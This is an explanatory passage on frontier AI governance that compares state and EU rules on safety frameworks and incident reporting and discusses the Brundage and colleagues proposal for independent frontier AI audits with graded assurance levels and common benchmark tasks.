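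Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could repair their systems. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that this worked only because one company chose to act responsibly. When Anthropic released Fable to the public two months later, officials worried about its safeguards and had to improvise a response.

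### What the laws require

Laws in three US states and the European Union's code of practice now put some pressure on all large developers:

| Rule | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days | No yearly audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No yearly audit |
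| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar to California's and New York's | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and show that evaluations are valid and reproducible | Outside tests, usually with at least 20 working days |

*New York RAISE Act* (2026), on the news site The Paypers, gives the US dates and reporting deadlines, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the Illinois audit rule. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

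None of the four appears to prescribe common tasks, harnesses or token budgets, so compliance alone would not make developers' scores comparable.

The penalties also depend partly on standards that developers write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A hospital under the same rule would choose its own dose tolerance and be fined for exceeding it, which would give it a reason to choose a wide one. The study found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for major decisions such as pausing development, which would make it hard for an auditor to show that a company had broken its promise.

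How much the Illinois audits change this will depend on what the auditors examine. If they only check whether a company followed its own framework, two companies could both pass with very different levels of risk. If they also rerun some of each company's tests under common settings, the results would begin to be comparable.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more ambitious plan, in which independent experts would use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, decision-making and the models it uses only internally. They would publish a summary, while company boards and in some cases regulators would see the full report. The findings would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held,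 for example after a major change to the model.

The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and look at the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

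A level describes the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the model, so a level 2 audit might conclude that a company's safeguards are poor. Companies could easily blur this distinction in their advertising, as a hospital would if it advertised that it had undergone a phantom test without mentioning whether it passed.

The proposal addresses several of the incentive problems. Governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy, much as trials make the phantom test a condition of joining. Insurers could make similar demands. A supervisory body would accredit auditors and could withdraw that status, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

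Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits could become a box-ticking exercise or lag behind the technology, and that the number of auditors would have to grow quickly without a loss of quality. They also see a risk in letting companies pay for their own audits, and call for urgent work on alternatives. Some of the contributors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain work and influence from the plan. That does not make the plan wrong, but it is a reason to have someone else assess whether the audits reduce risk.

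A more serious objection is that thorough audits alone would not make developers comparable. Under the proposal, auditors would follow a standard process but choose their own methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge. This is sensible when looking for an unknown weakness in one company. But if two auditors use different tasks and harnesses, their findings could differ for the same reasons that developers' own scores do.

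French hospitals have their quality control audited every year and their dose measured every three years. Frontier AI auditing is closer to the quality control audit, because it examines how a company works and whether its claims are true. Each AI audit could also include a counterpart to the dose measurement: a short set of common tasks, run on both the developer's model and a reference model, with a tolerance agreed in advance. This would add little work to an audit that already takes weeks, and it would show whether the developer's test set-up gives results consistent with everyone else's.
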